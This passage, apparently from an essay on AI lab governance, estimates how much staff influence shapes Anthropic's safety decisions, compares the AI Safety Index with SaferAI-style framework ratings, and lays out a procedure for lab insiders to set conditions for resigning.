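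As before, suppose that the odds start at 1 to 1. The restriction on Mythos might be 1.5 times as likely if staff have influence. The training delay, the 14-day wait and the evaluators probably all follow from Amodei's conclusion that AI was advancing too fast, so they should count as one sign. That sign also deserves only about 1.5, because a chief executive who already shared his staff's worries might have taken these steps without their influence. If removing the promise to pause was half as likely where staff had influence, then

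1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1,

or about 53%. Someone who thinks the removal was only a quarter as likely would get 36%. After a year of striking announcements, a careful reader could reasonably end up close to where they started.

An outsider deciding whether to trust Anthropic may not care whether its staff or its chief executive deserves the credit for its caution, but that caution doesn't guarantee safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. On that view, even a sincere six-week delay achieves little by itself.

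### What published ratings measure

Ratings save outsiders a lot of work but mostly measure things other than insiders' influence. For the *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing, safety frameworks and whistleblowing. Each company's overall score is its average across the areas, with a C worth 2.0 and an A worth 4.0. Anthropic scored highest at 2.66, followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01.

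An average can hide the grade that matters most to a reader. Anthropic earned a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The D+ is more relevant to someone worried mainly about extinction.

The Index relies on public information and companies' survey answers, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful. It also says its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure. Google DeepMind reported that it had fully implemented its framework, while OpenAI said it was still implementing its own. Google DeepMind is not necessarily ahead, because a company can fully implement a modest framework sooner than a demanding one.

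Stelling and colleagues score only what companies have promised in their frameworks. They rate each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if it does not mention a practice to 100% if its commitment is exemplary, and give less credit for vague wording than for firm promises. They calculate that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could promise much more than they do without inventing anything new.

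These scores don't measure whether companies keep their promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing them. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that still included the promise to pause. Stelling's organisation, SaferAI, helped the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for each score, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

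Ratings can disagree because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while the *AI Safety Index* puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Meta's framework described threats in more detail, but the Index also considers research, testing and the treatment of whistleblowers. Agreement between the two ratings about a framework is less reassuring than it seems, because the Index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

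Neither rating records whether an employee objected to a decision, whether the decision changed, or what the company had planned before. The Index's evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI's break-in and the pauses that followed. The most useful parts for judging influence are details not visible in the overall grades, such as who can overrule the safety advisers and how the company has treated people who complained.

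### A procedure for the insider

Insiders can see much more than a rating can, but the job may gradually change how they interpret it. They can prepare for this before they start:

1. Write down the conditions for leaving. Some should prompt a serious rethink and others a resignation. "The company stops caring about safety" is too vague to check. "The company releases a model before finishing the tests its framework requires" is specific enough.
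2. Name an outside reviewer. This should be someone who owns no shares in the company, does not hope to work there and is willing to say unwelcome things. The insider can't share secrets with the reviewer, so some of the conditions should depend on public facts.
3. Limit financial dependence. An employee who earns $500,000 and could earn $180,000 elsewhere can leave fairly easily if she spends $150,000 a year, but not if she spends $400,000. She should also plan as if shares that have not yet vested were worth nothing.
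4. Set review dates, perhaps every six months. They should not fall just before shares vest, when it is most tempting to wait a little longer.

At each review, the insider lists the objections she made, what happened to each, and any she postponed. Suppose Ana, the researcher in the earlier example, made five objections in her first six months, and two of them changed a decision. She also postponed a complaint about the time allowed for testing because a bigger decision was coming. If she has postponed it again by the second review, she must either raise it within a month or admit to the reviewer that she does not intend to. This makes the effectiveness trap easier to notice, though she may still have good reasons to wait.

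If a condition for leaving is met, she should not have to resign the same day. She might be the only person able to fix the problem, or the company might have broken its rule by accident. But if she stays, she should have to explain why to the reviewer, who should ask whether she would have accepted that explanation before she took the job.

An insider can still rewrite her conditions just before they would apply, just as a company can rewrite its safety framework, so the reviewer should keep a dated copy of the original conditions.
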